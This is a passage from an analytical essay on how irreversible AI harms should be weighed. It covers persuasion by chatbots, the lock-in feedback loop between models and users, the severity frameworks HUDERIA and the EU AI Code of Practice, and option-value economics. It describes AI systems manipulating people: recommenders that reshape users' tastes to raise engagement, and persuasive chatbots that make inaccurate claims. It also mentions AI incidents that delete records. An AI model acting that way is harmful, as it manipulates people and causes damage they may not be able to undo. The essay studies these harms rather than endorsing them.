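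These experiments measured what remains after a conversation ends, but a persistent optimizer would keep talking. Suppose a monthly conversation with a chatbot moves someone nine points each time, and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The shift eventually settles at 15 points just after each conversation and six just before the next. If the conversations then stop, it falls from 15 points to six after one month, 2.4 after two and about one after three. On these assumptions, an assessor who looked only at the years of regular conversations would think the change permanent, although most of it would disappear within three months of the last one.

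Real persuasion is probably less regular. Later conversations may have less effect than the first, or repetition may make a change in view last. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, researchers sent 2,588 people one or three messages about climate change and followed them for up to ten weeks. Repetition made the effect more durable, but only in the short term. This is slight evidence against the idea that repetition makes a change permanent, though three messages are far fewer than people see in a daily feed.

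### When models and users repeat one another

A chatbot may also entrench beliefs without trying to persuade anyone, if it learns from its users and they learn from it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this feedback loop could lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly shift. They support the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

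To see how the mathematical model works, suppose 100 people are estimating some quantity, such as how many jobs AI will eliminate in their town. Every week, each of them collects a little imperfect evidence and consults the same AI, which forms its own estimate from theirs. The people and the AI give more weight to more confident estimates, but the AI counts only a fraction λ₁ of each person's confidence, and each person counts only a fraction λ₂ of the AI's. The people treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own earlier views. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI then bases its next estimate on theirs.

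For each unit of confidence that enters this loop, the AI adopts a fraction λ₁, and each of the 100 people then adopts a fraction λ₂ of that, so together they gain 100λ₁λ₂ units without any new evidence. If this product is below one, the added confidence shrinks every round and new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. If it is above one, the added confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so the group's early errors become permanent. With 100 people, the product exceeds one whenever both fractions exceed 0.1. In a numerical test with the product at 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value.

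This fits the definition of lock-in well, because the amount of contrary evidence needed to change the group's mind grows with each round. If the AI gives each person as much weight in a crowd of millions as in a group of 100, the product rises with the number of users, and lock-in seems almost certain for a chatbot with millions of them. But if the AI treats the average of its users' views as one person's view, so that λ₁ is one hundredth with 100 people, the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking counteracts the loop.

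The simulation replaced people with 100 copies of a small language model. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that could see everyone's opinions. On all four topics, opinions that started out varied ended up clustered near one extreme. This shows the loop can run in ordinary language as well as in equations. However, the agents had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside, so nothing in the simulation could easily have corrected them.

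The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. If the loop operates, users' messages should become less varied, especially after OpenAI replaces a model with a version trained on newer human data. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in the messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. This variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, so the overall trend is inconclusive.

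The changes of version gave more support. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates with data, though some other measures did not show this. A further analysis of the heaviest users, which controlled for who they were, found a fall on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred. People might, for example, have started using a new version for different tasks.

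Even if the new versions did cause the drops, less varied messages do not establish that people held false beliefs, and the records do not show whether anyone found it hard to change their mind. Researchers have observed a possible early sign of this loop locking a population into a false belief, but nobody has yet observed the lock-in itself.

### Which preferences should judge the change

Suppose an assessor establishes that the app did change Maya's taste. She now enjoys the rants and doesn't want to go back to documentaries. When a hospital loses its records, patients want it to have them both before and after the loss, so everyone knows what restoration would mean. But the app changed the wishes that would normally settle the question. It is therefore unclear whether restoring the earlier state means giving Maya what she wanted in January or what she wants now.

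The choice of standard can change which option scores higher. By Maya's tastes at the time, rants score 13 and documentaries 12. By her January tastes, rants would be worth only 4 in each month, so they score 8 and documentaries 12. Carroll and colleagues found the same reversal among their simulated users. They compared a short-sighted recommender, a long-sighted one, and a long-sighted one penalised for changing users' preferences. They judged the recommendations by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

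| Preferences used as the standard | Short-sighted | Long-sighted | Long-sighted with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they began with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Of the three recommenders, the long-sighted one without the penalty does best by users' preferences at the time and worst by the other two standards.

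If we judge harm by a person's earlier preferences, satisfying wants that a system created doesn't count in the system's favour. But this standard also counts every change of mind as harm. A woman who hated opera until a friend took her to one has not been harmed, and neither has a man who lost a prejudice after getting to know his neighbours. We would also have to choose which earlier preferences to use, and it is not obvious why Maya's tastes in January should count for more than those she had at fifteen.

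Judging by later preferences respects Maya as she is now, and she is the one who has to live with the result. But by this standard, a change looks better the more thoroughly the system has altered the person. Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary engagement metrics already have this flaw. A recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as the user kept watching.

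A more promising standard is whether Maya would endorse the change if she knew how it came about. She might feel used if she learned that the app showed her rants because viewers who acquire the taste watch more the following month. The opera lover can learn how she came to love opera and still be glad of it. A practical version of this test is possible for persuasion by chatbots. In the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, about 30 per cent of the model's factual claims were inaccurate, against 16 per cent on average. A participant could review the false claims and decide whether the rest still supported her new opinion.

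The difficulty is that the person answering has already changed. If watching the rants has made Maya distrust anyone who criticises them, she may dismiss the explanation or approve of what the app did. The wording of the explanation could also sway her. An assessor can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by asking people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept. In January, Maya could have said that she was happy to discover new interests but did not want an app to make her angrier because anger kept her watching. She would have been judging the method before it affected her, without having to predict what she would come to like.

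Informed endorsement seems the best of these standards because it is the only one that distinguishes learning from manipulation. An assessor can be fairly confident when all three give the same result. If the results differ, the assessor should state which standard they used, since someone who chose another might reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

Factual beliefs are easier to deal with than tastes, because evidence provides a standard that does not depend on what anyone wants. If a chatbot has convinced someone of a falsehood, the remedy is accurate information. Restoring the earlier belief would not help if it was also wrong.

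### Is changing someone back also manipulation?

Suppose the app's owners regret what happened and quietly fill Maya's feed with documentaries until she likes them again. Their better motive would not make this respectful, especially if she now prefers the rants, because they would be using the same method as before and she would have no more say in it. If manipulation means influencing people in ways that bypass their judgement, the owners would be manipulating her again.

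They could instead tell her what the app did and offer to reset her recommendations. X could similarly show users the accounts they started following while the algorithm was on and let them unfollow any they no longer wanted. Such offers let people reconsider without deciding for them what they should like. The offers can still influence people, since the wording matters and many people accept whatever is easiest, but users can see what is happening and refuse.

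Stopping the influence does not count as changing someone back. If the app stops favouring rants, Maya may drift towards documentaries or keep searching for rants herself. No feed is perfectly neutral, because each has to put something first. A chronological feed favours people who post often, and Carroll and colleagues use a random feed only to approximate having no recommender. Still, a feed that influences Maya incidentally differs from one that selects clips for their effect on her tastes.

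That difference also matters for prevention. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because good arguments and new evidence should be able to change minds. Penalising a recommender for any departure from users' initial tastes gives it an incentive to preserve those tastes. If Maya were about to discover opera, the recommender could score better by keeping opera out of her feed. It would be protecting her from manipulation by keeping her tastes the same, which is actively maintained lock-in. Carroll and colleagues recognise this danger, and their penalty only partly offsets the reward for engagement.

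If Maya understands the offer of a reset and turns it down, we should not call her change of taste irreversible, because she could have reversed it. If her new tastes lead her to harass a politician, other people can stop the harassment without claiming a right to restore her old tastes. The change comes closest to being irreversible if it has left her unwilling to consider any account of how it happened. An open offer will not persuade her then, and any method that might still work would manipulate her again.

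## Why irreversible outcomes may deserve extra weight

A profession may lose a skill for good once nobody is left to teach it. An assessor needs a further reason to take that loss more seriously than a reversible one of the same magnitude. People who think irreversible losses deserve more weight usually give one of four reasons: the decision that caused the loss may turn out to be a mistake, no remedy may reach the victims, money cannot replace some things, or later generations may have to live with a choice they cannot correct.

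Each reason for giving irreversible outcomes extra weight might show that the harm itself is more serious and so deserves a higher severity score. Or it might show only that people should decide differently, for instance by running a trial first, even though the harm is no worse. A severity score applies to a harm wherever it occurs, while a rule about trials helps only where a trial could reveal something.

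### Keeping a choice open until more is known

Economists' standard argument for caution comes from two papers about forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

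The argument applies when the authorities do not know how much people will value the forest in twenty years but will know more by the time they have to choose again. Only keeping the forest lets them use that knowledge, because they can still fell it later but could not bring it back once felled. What they learn must also be able to change their decision. If logging would be the better choice whatever they found out, they would gain nothing by waiting.

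When all of this holds, the flexible choice is worth more than a comparison of averages suggests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. This extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Economists were already using "option value" to mean what people would pay to keep open the chance of visiting a wilderness they may never visit. Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion and is never negative, whereas option value, according to Fisher (1997) in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, depends on people's attitude to risk and can be negative.

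### A hospital that can wait a year

Suppose the hospital could let an AI system sort its referrals, the letters in which family doctors ask for a specialist appointment. It would have to close the office that sorts them now, and the staff would find other jobs. We can measure the benefits and harms to patients and the hospital in points. The first year brings 10 points. After that, there is a 0.6 probability that the system works well and brings another 40 points, and a 0.4 probability that it overlooks urgent cases in a way nobody can fix, for a loss of 50. If the hospital waits a year before deciding, it gives up the first 10 points.

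| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 + 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 | 14 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the outcome, then deploy only if it is good | 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 | 24 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw at cost *K* if the outcome is bad | 10 + 0.6 × 40 − 0.4*K* | 34 − 0.4*K* |

If the hospital will learn nothing during the year, it should deploy now, because deploying now is worth 14 points and waiting is worth 4. If a trial elsewhere will reveal the outcome, waiting is worth 24 points, so the hospital should wait. The chance to learn adds 20 points to the value of waiting. Fisher's formula gives the same figure by subtracting the value of the best choice made on averages alone from the average value of the best choice made after learning.

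Waiting loses the hospital 10 of the 20 points, so being able to postpone the decision leaves it 10 points better off than if it had to decide at once. The value of postponing differs here from the value of the information, although Fisher treats them as equivalent. They differ because a hospital that expected to learn nothing would not have waited. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) reached a matching rule for business investment, that a business should commit only when deferring costs more than the information is worth.

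Few trials reveal every fault. Suppose the trial never flags a good system as bad but detects a bad one only with probability *s*. Waiting is then worth 4 + 20*s*, which exceeds 14 only if *s* is above one half, so a year's delay is not worthwhile if the trial would miss most bad systems.

The last row of the table shows the value of being able to withdraw the system. Deploying at once is better than waiting for a perfect trial as long as withdrawal loses fewer than 25 points. If withdrawal lost more than 50, the hospital would do better to keep the bad system. If a few of the old staff stayed on call, so that withdrawal lost only 10, deploying would have a value of 30. Keeping them could therefore use up to 6 points, and deploying would still be at least as good as waiting.

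This argument gives no reason to rate the harm to patients as more severe. Cancelling the trial lowers the value of waiting from 24 points to 4, but an overlooked tumour is just as bad for the patient either way. It would be strange if scheduling a trial raised the severity score. In a passage Sunstein quotes, Arrow and Fisher propose that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails." This adjustment applies to the value of the decision, not to the severity of the harm. Here the lost option is worth 20 points, the difference between waiting with the trial and waiting without it. Subtracting 20 from the 14 points for committing gives −6, which is 10 less than the 4 points for waiting and learning nothing. Waiting was ahead by the same margin before the adjustment, at 24 points to 14. An assessor who also raised the severity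 of the overlooked tumours would be counting the lost option twice.

The loss from withdrawing does affect how much harm occurs. If the hospital can withdraw at a loss of 15 points, a bad outcome results in a loss of 15 points instead of 50. An assessor can account for this by estimating the harm that would follow, without adding any weight for irreversibility.

### When people learn only by deploying

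In the forest example, people learn more over time, whether or not anyone cuts down a tree. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the same assumption about AI. In their model, sectors of an economy can switch one at a time to a new technology. A disaster may reveal that the technology does great damage, and some sectors that have switched may then be unable to switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that none will happen. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

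This result depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back at once, the planner would adopt the technology wherever it already produced more than the old one, because in the model the technology does no damage until the disaster occurs. Surprisingly, once adoption is under way, faster improvement in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities.

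Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed independent learning mostly for simplicity. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much depends on that assumption. He was responding to their work and to calls for delay such as the 2023 open letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. If a harm appears only when people use a system, they learn nothing about it during a pause.

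Waiting would then be worth only 4 points to the hospital, so it should deploy at once even if it could not withdraw later. If it can withdraw without loss, deploying is worth 34. It might even deploy a system that it expected to do harm at first. If the first year brought a loss of 5 points instead of a gain of 10, deploying with the option to withdraw without loss would still be worth 19, because the hospital would find out whether it could have the 40.

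A hospital can also start small. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a harmful system equals the share of users who have adopted it. If the hospital starts with a share *x* of its referrals and can never take that share back, the value is 4 + 30*x* − 20*x*². The best share is three-quarters, which is worth 15.25 points, slightly more than full deployment. But a much smaller trial is often enough to reveal a fault. If a tenth of the referrals would certainly reveal it, starting with that tenth is worth 23 points, almost as much as learning the outcome without deploying.

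Small trials can detect harms that appear patient by patient, such as missed tumours. They reveal much less about harms that arise only once most people use a system. A trial of rent-setting software in one building would not show what happens when the same program sets rents for most of the flats in a district. By the time such harms appear, the technology is hard to change (the Collingridge dilemma), so neither waiting nor a small trial helps much. The hospital would do better to make sure, before it deploys the system, that it can easily stop using it.

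Some uncertainties will remain under either policy. Another year of research may show how much a video app changed Maya's tastes, but not whether her old or new tastes are the right standard for judging the change. If that second question is the reason for delaying the decision, the delay has no quasi-option value.

### When waiting does damage of its own

Suppose the referral system would be worth 25 points in its first year because it spots urgent cases that tired clerks overlook. Committing is then worth 29 points, which is more than waiting for even a perfect trial is worth. Deaths caused by waiting are as irreversible as deaths caused by the system's mistakes.

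Precautions can also use up money that can't be recovered. If the trial needs equipment that costs 12 points and has no other use, waiting is worth 12 instead of 24, and the hospital should commit. Sunstein makes this point in response to Richard Posner, an American judge who argued that cutting emissions early creates an option to slow warming more cheaply later. Sunstein agrees that early cuts are probably right, but points out that a country can't recover what it spends on them. When both choices involve irreversible losses, decision-makers have to estimate how large and how likely each loss is.

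The people who make sacrifices to preserve flexibility may not be those who benefit from it. Sunstein warns that the burden can fall on those least able to bear it, such as poor countries asked to limit their emissions. At the hospital, a delay would burden patients whose referrals are waiting now, while later patients would benefit from a safer system.

### When better information favours less caution

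The irreversibility effect is economists' term for the idea that the more people expect to learn, the more careful they should be to keep their options open. It does not always hold, even when people will learn something useful whatever they do and waiting harms nobody.

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) analysed how expecting better information before a second decision affects the first. If the first decision is all or nothing, as with the hospital's office, expecting better information never favours the irreversible choice. Similarly, if a planner can pave over any share of a stretch of farmland, the more the planner expects to learn, the less land it makes sense to pave at first.

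But the effect can reverse when the first decision also determines how well off people will be later. In Epstein's example, a woman divides her wealth between spending now and saving, and will learn something about the return on her savings before she decides how much to reinvest. Spending is irreversible. Better information lets her use her savings more effectively, which is a reason to save more, but it also improves her prospects, which is a reason to worry less and spend more today.

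In Epstein's model, which reason is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how much she dislikes proportional gambles. At a relative risk aversion of one, the two reasons cancel out, and she is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve everything she can spend. Better information makes her save more if she would take that bet. If she would refuse it, better information makes her spend more now, which leaves her with fewer options later.

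Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar dividing line for harms that build up with exposure, such as those from asbestos or carbon dioxide. A society that expects better science has a reason to do less now, because it can cut its exposure later if the news is bad. It also has a reason to cut exposure now, because planning to adjust to the news means bearing more risk in the future. The second reason outweighs the first only if people's "prudence", which measures how much they save against future risks, is more than twice their risk aversion. When relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, this requires it to be below one. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions restrictive but plausible. However, many people would refuse to stake their whole standard of living on a coin toss, and the model implies that a society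 of such people should take less preventive action now if it expects better science.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later.

These exceptions concern only how the prospect of learning more should change a decision. A toxic substance is just as toxic while research is under way, and there may be good reasons to restrict it at once. For AI systems, the case for waiting is clearest when the decision is a single irreversible step, such as closing the last training programme for a skill. The case is weaker when people can choose how much to use a system each year and the harm grows with use.

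### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, many laws and treaties direct governments to act against some dangers before the science is settled. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and forbids governments to postpone cost-effective measures on the grounds that full scientific certainty is lacking. Because of the word "or", it could cover a harm that is irreversible but trivial. A 1995 French law covers only damages that are both "large and irreversible", as Gollier and colleagues translate it.

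Sunstein prefers the second approach. He argues that an irreversible change does not justify costly precautions unless it is for the worse and reasonably large. On one reading he considers, irreversibility is an aspect of how serious a harm is, "a kind of amplifier" of its magnitude. This reading has some merit, since losing the use of a kidney for thirty years is worse than losing it for one, and a severity score should reflect the difference. But an assessor who has counted all thirty years has already included the amplifier, and would exaggerate the harm by multiplying it again for irreversibility.

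His main criticism of the precautionary principle is that precautions create dangers of their own. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which also carry a risk of irreversible harm, so the principle can both require and forbid the same policy. Applied strictly, the principle would stop our hospital from using the referral system and also from leaving referrals to tired clerks.

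Sunstein would keep a narrower principle, that regulators who face an irreversible loss, and do not know how large or likely it is, should be willing to pay something to keep their options open. The amount depends on the details. This principle applies the option-value argument to policy, so it has the same exceptions and gives no more reason than that argument does to raise a severity score.

Federal law requires American agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Some appeals courts used to apply a strict rule, presuming irreparable damage whenever an agency had failed to do this properly, so they were likely to order the project stopped. In 1987 the Supreme Court replaced that presumption with a more flexible approach and told judges to weigh the harms on each side. Two years later Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, gave a better reason for stopping work.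 He reasoned that officials are less likely to abandon a project they have nearly finished, so a late study may change nothing. The same reasoning would apply equally to a hospital that planned to evaluate its referral system only after closing the old office. It supports a rule about when evaluation should happen, whether the possible harm is mild or grave.

### When no remedy can reach the victim

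Irreversibility can also matter when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the referral system leaves two patients in equally severe pain for a year before the hospital discovers the error. The hospital treats one of them, apologises and pays him £20,000. The other died in an unrelated accident the week before, so the hospital can do nothing for her. Her year of pain was no worse than his, but she can never receive anything for it.

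If a severity score measures the harm that remains after any remedy, an irreversible harm should score higher than an otherwise identical harm that is remedied. If the score is calculated as if nobody receives a remedy, the two harms should score the same, and adding weight for irreversibility would count the missing remedy twice. An assessor therefore has to say which of these the score measures.

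The lack of a remedy also affects whether someone may impose a risk at all. A delivery company can partly justify the risk of scratching parked cars by promising to pay for repairs. It cannot justify the risk of killing pedestrians that way, because the payment would go to someone other than the victim. Yet few people would ban deliveries. The company has to rely on other justifications, such as careful driving and the fact that pedestrians also receive parcels. Similarly, a hospital that uses AI for life-and-death decisions cannot rely on insurance alone. It needs to show that it has taken reasonable steps to prevent deaths and that the patients who bear the risk also stand to benefit.

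### When money is the wrong kind of thing

Sunstein distinguishes two conceptions of irreversibility. The first is option value, which he thinks fits climate change best. The second is the loss of something unique that money cannot replace, and he thinks this fits the extinction of species. An artificial watercourse might carry as much water as a wild river, but people who valued the river for its origins and history would not accept it as a replacement.

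The second conception depends on the claim that people do not value all goods along a single metric. Sunstein (1994) also applies this claim to law more broadly in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*. He accepts that people trade goods they value in different ways against one another all the time. Parents pay for some safety measures for their children and not for others, but this does not mean they regard a child as equivalent to a sum of money.

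The fact that something is irreplaceable is no reason to give its loss a higher severity score. A child's first drawing is irreplaceable, but for most families losing it would be less serious than a curable case of pneumonia. A severity score is a single scale, so raising it cannot express the idea that a loss cannot be measured on a single scale. The points in the hospital example have the same limitation, because they treat money saved and tumours missed as amounts of one thing.

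The argument does support a rule that assessors should describe such losses separately, in words, before anyone adds up the figures. Suppose a project would save the hospital £2 million but expose 300 patients' diagnoses. Managers who saw only a net benefit of £1.4 million would not know that the project exposed anyone's diagnosis. With a separate description, they would know what they were giving up. They must still decide, and if they approve the project, they accept the exposure in exchange for the money. Sunstein concedes that nobody can avoid putting at least an implicit price on such losses.

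### When later people cannot correct a mistake

Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of hospital waiting lists for the next fifty years and makes its rules impossible to change. Even if the rules turn out well, patients in 2060 will have no say in how their hospitals treat them. Nothing is lost in that case under the option-value argument, because nobody would have wanted to change the rules, but there is still a loss under the moral argument, because people have lost the authority to decide something that matters to them.

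One objection is that later generations will probably be richer and know more, so they will be better able to handle the problems they inherit. Sunstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw little sense in making today's poorer people pay for problems that richer people will face. This is a fair point about problems that money and knowledge can solve, but it does not apply to a system that nobody can change.

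A stronger objection is that people sometimes have good reason to limit their successors' choices, as they do with constitutions. Sunstein calls the benefit "precommitment value". If a hospital permanently prevented its software from selling patients' records, future managers would lose an option, but patients would be safer. So whether the loss of a choice counts as a harm depends on whose choice it was and whether they could fairly have used it. Managers have no claim to keep the power to sell records, but patients do have a claim to some say in how waiting lists work.

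When people lose a power they had a claim to, the assessor should list that loss as a separate harm with its own severity rating. The waiting-list system might then receive two ratings, one for harm to any patients it treats badly and one for the loss of control by everyone who depends on it. Raising the first rating because the system is permanent would overstate those patients' suffering, and if the system treated nobody badly, there would be no first rating to raise.

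## Where existing risk frameworks place reversibility

Suppose an AI model manages the records of every hospital in two countries, and one morning it deletes them all. One country restores everything from backups by the next day, but the other has no backups. The two losses are equally likely and, that morning, equally bad. Whether an assessor treats the second country's loss differently depends on the risk framework they use. Some frameworks include reversibility in severity, some use it as a criterion for which risks to assess, which uses of AI to regulate or how soon a company must report an incident, and some leave it out.

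### Part of severity

Human rights assessments make reversibility part of severity. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a guide to assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and governments and companies may follow all of its guide, part of it or none. HUDERIA builds severity from three variables:

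- *Scale*: how serious the harm is.
- *Scope*: how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts.
- *Reversibility*: how far those affected can return to "their pre-impact situation or equivalent".

Probability is a fourth variable, separate from severity. HUDERIA credits this definition of severity to earlier human rights documents, including the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

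By this definition, the loss is more severe in the country without backups. The team doing the assessment decides how much more severe it is. The Council of Europe suggests only that they consider a method for combining the variables, such as a formula, a matrix or a set of rules.

The choice of method can determine which of two harms is judged worse. Suppose a hospital's team rates scale, scope and reversibility from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst. In one incident, a faulty update cancels 10,000 patients' appointments, and staff spend weeks rebooking them. The team rates this 2 for scale, 4 for scope and 2 for reversibility. In another, a leak exposes the diagnoses of 40 patients. The team rates this 3 for scale, 1 for scope and 4 for reversibility.

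| Method | Cancelled appointments | Leaked diagnoses | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ratings | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| Multiply the ratings | 16 | 12 | Cancelled appointments |
| Multiply, but put any harm with a 4 for reversibility at the top | 16 | 12, moved to the top | Leaked diagnoses |

So far the team has rated scope by counting patients, but scope in HUDERIA also includes the time frame, and the leak is permanent. If the team raises the leak's scope from 1 to 2 for that reason, the product of its ratings becomes 24, and the leak ranks above the cancelled appointments.

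Whether this counts the same fact twice depends on what the time frame measures. It could measure how long a harm would last if nobody acted, which is persistence and is separate from reversibility. It could also measure how long the harm will last once people have done what they can to repair it. In that case the time frame already depends on reversibility, so rating both gives permanence extra weight. HUDERIA does not specify which to use.

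A team could also count vulnerability more than once. HUDERIA directs assessors to consider who would suffer a harm most acutely when they rate scale, who is most exposed to it when they rate scope, and who would find it hardest to recover when they rate reversibility. These are different questions, and a patient without savings may be worse off on all three, but a team in a hurry could easily repeat one answer without considering each question separately.

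HUDERIA also lists reversibility beside scale, scope and probability as one of four variables that can set the level of risk. A team could therefore follow the guide and score reversibility separately. The guide gives only a few hints about how to combine the variables. For human rights, the Council of Europe suggests paying attention both to grave harms that affect few people and to mild harms that affect many. For democracy and the rule of law, it suggests paying attention to widespread and long-lasting effects. Neither suggestion mentions reversibility, so they don't help a team decide how much weight to give it.

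Reversibility also matters when a team decides which harm to address first. Suppose that on Monday the hospital discovers last month's leak of diagnoses and a deletion of records whose only backup expires on Friday. The leak may be more severe, but the hospital can do little about it now, while each day of delay brings the deletion closer to being permanent. HUDERIA gives this kind of delay as an example of when a team needs to set priorities, and tells the team to be guided by the probability and severity of each harm. A team that rated the deletion as it stood on Monday, when it was still easy to reverse, might work on the leak first and lose the records. To avoid this, the team would have to rate the deletion as it will be after Friday if nobody acts.

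Australia's guidance for government bodies also puts reversibility inside severity, but without a rating of its own and only for some kinds of harm.

### A sign that a risk is systemic

The European Union has a voluntary code for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Independent experts prepared the code, published in July 2025, to help these companies comply with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers systemic risks, which come from the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU's market and could spread widely.

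A company that signs the code first lists risks that might be systemic, then analyses the characteristics of each and decides which are. Samwald and colleagues distinguish three essential characteristics, which come from the AI Act, from six contributing ones. One contributing characteristic is that a risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse". This covers both strict and practical irreversibility, because it includes permanent changes as well as those that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". The other five describe risks that grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, arise quickly, set off further risks, or involve a few people or events doing disproportionate damage.

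A risk can therefore be systemic even if people could easily reverse the harm, and an irreversible harm does not make a risk systemic by itself. The code also names four risks that every signatory must assess whatever their characteristics:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

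Reversibility can affect only whether a company adds other risks to these four. For example, a company might add the accidental deletion of two countries' hospital records, and one reason to do so would be that one of the countries has no backups.

Once a company has identified a systemic risk, it must estimate "the probability and severity of harm". The code does not specify whether severity includes reversibility. The company must consider what it learned while identifying the risk, which may include that the harm is hard to reverse, but it decides how much this affects the estimate. It may express the estimate as a single score such as "moderate", as a cell in a matrix, or as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros.

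Estimates in euros can make an irreversible loss look smaller than a reversible one. Suppose restoring the records costs €5 million in the country with backups. In the other country nobody can restore them, so nobody spends anything on restoration. The estimate will be lower there, even though the loss is worse, unless the company also puts a price on the missing records and on what happens to patients without them.

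The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, usually by comparing the model with capability tiers. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about how the model may improve, how good the assessment was and how well the safeguards work. The margin must also be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so a company could argue for a wider one when the harm would be irreversible, although the code does not name irreversibility as a reason.

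### A deadline for reporting

Irreversibility can also determine how quickly people have to act, as it did when the European Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to competing AI assistants before finishing its investigation. The code uses it to set how quickly signatories must report serious incidents. A signatory whose model is involved in one must send a first report to the European AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. Samwald and colleagues set the following deadlines, which run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement and allow for exceptional circumstances.

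| What the incident led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

In the country without backups, the company would have two days to report the loss if hospital records count as critical infrastructure. That deadline would not apply in the other country, where staff restored the records the next day. There, the company would have ten days if a patient died and fifteen if a patient's health was seriously harmed. It might not have to report if nobody was seriously harmed and the incident met none of the other conditions.

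These deadlines are not ordered by how irreversible the harms are. Death is completely irreversible, but the company has five times as long to report a death as to report a disruption of infrastructure. The code does not explain the order. A plausible reason is that a broken power grid or water supply keeps endangering people, so authorities can still prevent further harm if they hear about it quickly.

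The two-day rule depends on what "irreversible" means. Engineers can eventually rebuild almost any power station or pipeline, so hardly any disruption of infrastructure is strictly irreversible. To be of much use, the rule has to cover practical irreversibility, but the code doesn't specify how long or expensive a repair must be. If an incident destroyed a large transformer and the electricity company needed a year to replace it, one AI company might report this within two days, while another might decide that the disruption was long but not irreversible.

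Two days may also be too short to find out whether the damage can be repaired. Jason Lemkin at first believed that his deleted database was permanently lost, and he recovered it only because he tried. A company that waits for its engineers to find out may miss the deadline. Reporting early is safer, and the code makes it easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The company must update its incident report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to assess and reduce the systemic risk and "to rectify the harm, if possible". Because the company has to rectify the harm only if possible, it can close an incident even when the harm is irreversible.

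### A reason to regulate a use of AI more strictly

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts extra obligations on uses of AI that it lists as high-risk. Before adding a use to the list, the Commission must consider several factors set out in Article 7, including how far the outcome of using a system is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it. Under the same clause, which myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)* reproduces in full, an outcome with an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

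Under this addition, the backups matter only if the deletion harmed nobody's health, safety or rights. If it harmed any patient's health, the outcome does not count as easily reversible in either country, even though one of them had its records back the next day. The Act's rules on high-risk AI exist to protect health, safety and rights, so most of the uses that the Commission might consider adding will fail the test of easy reversibility.

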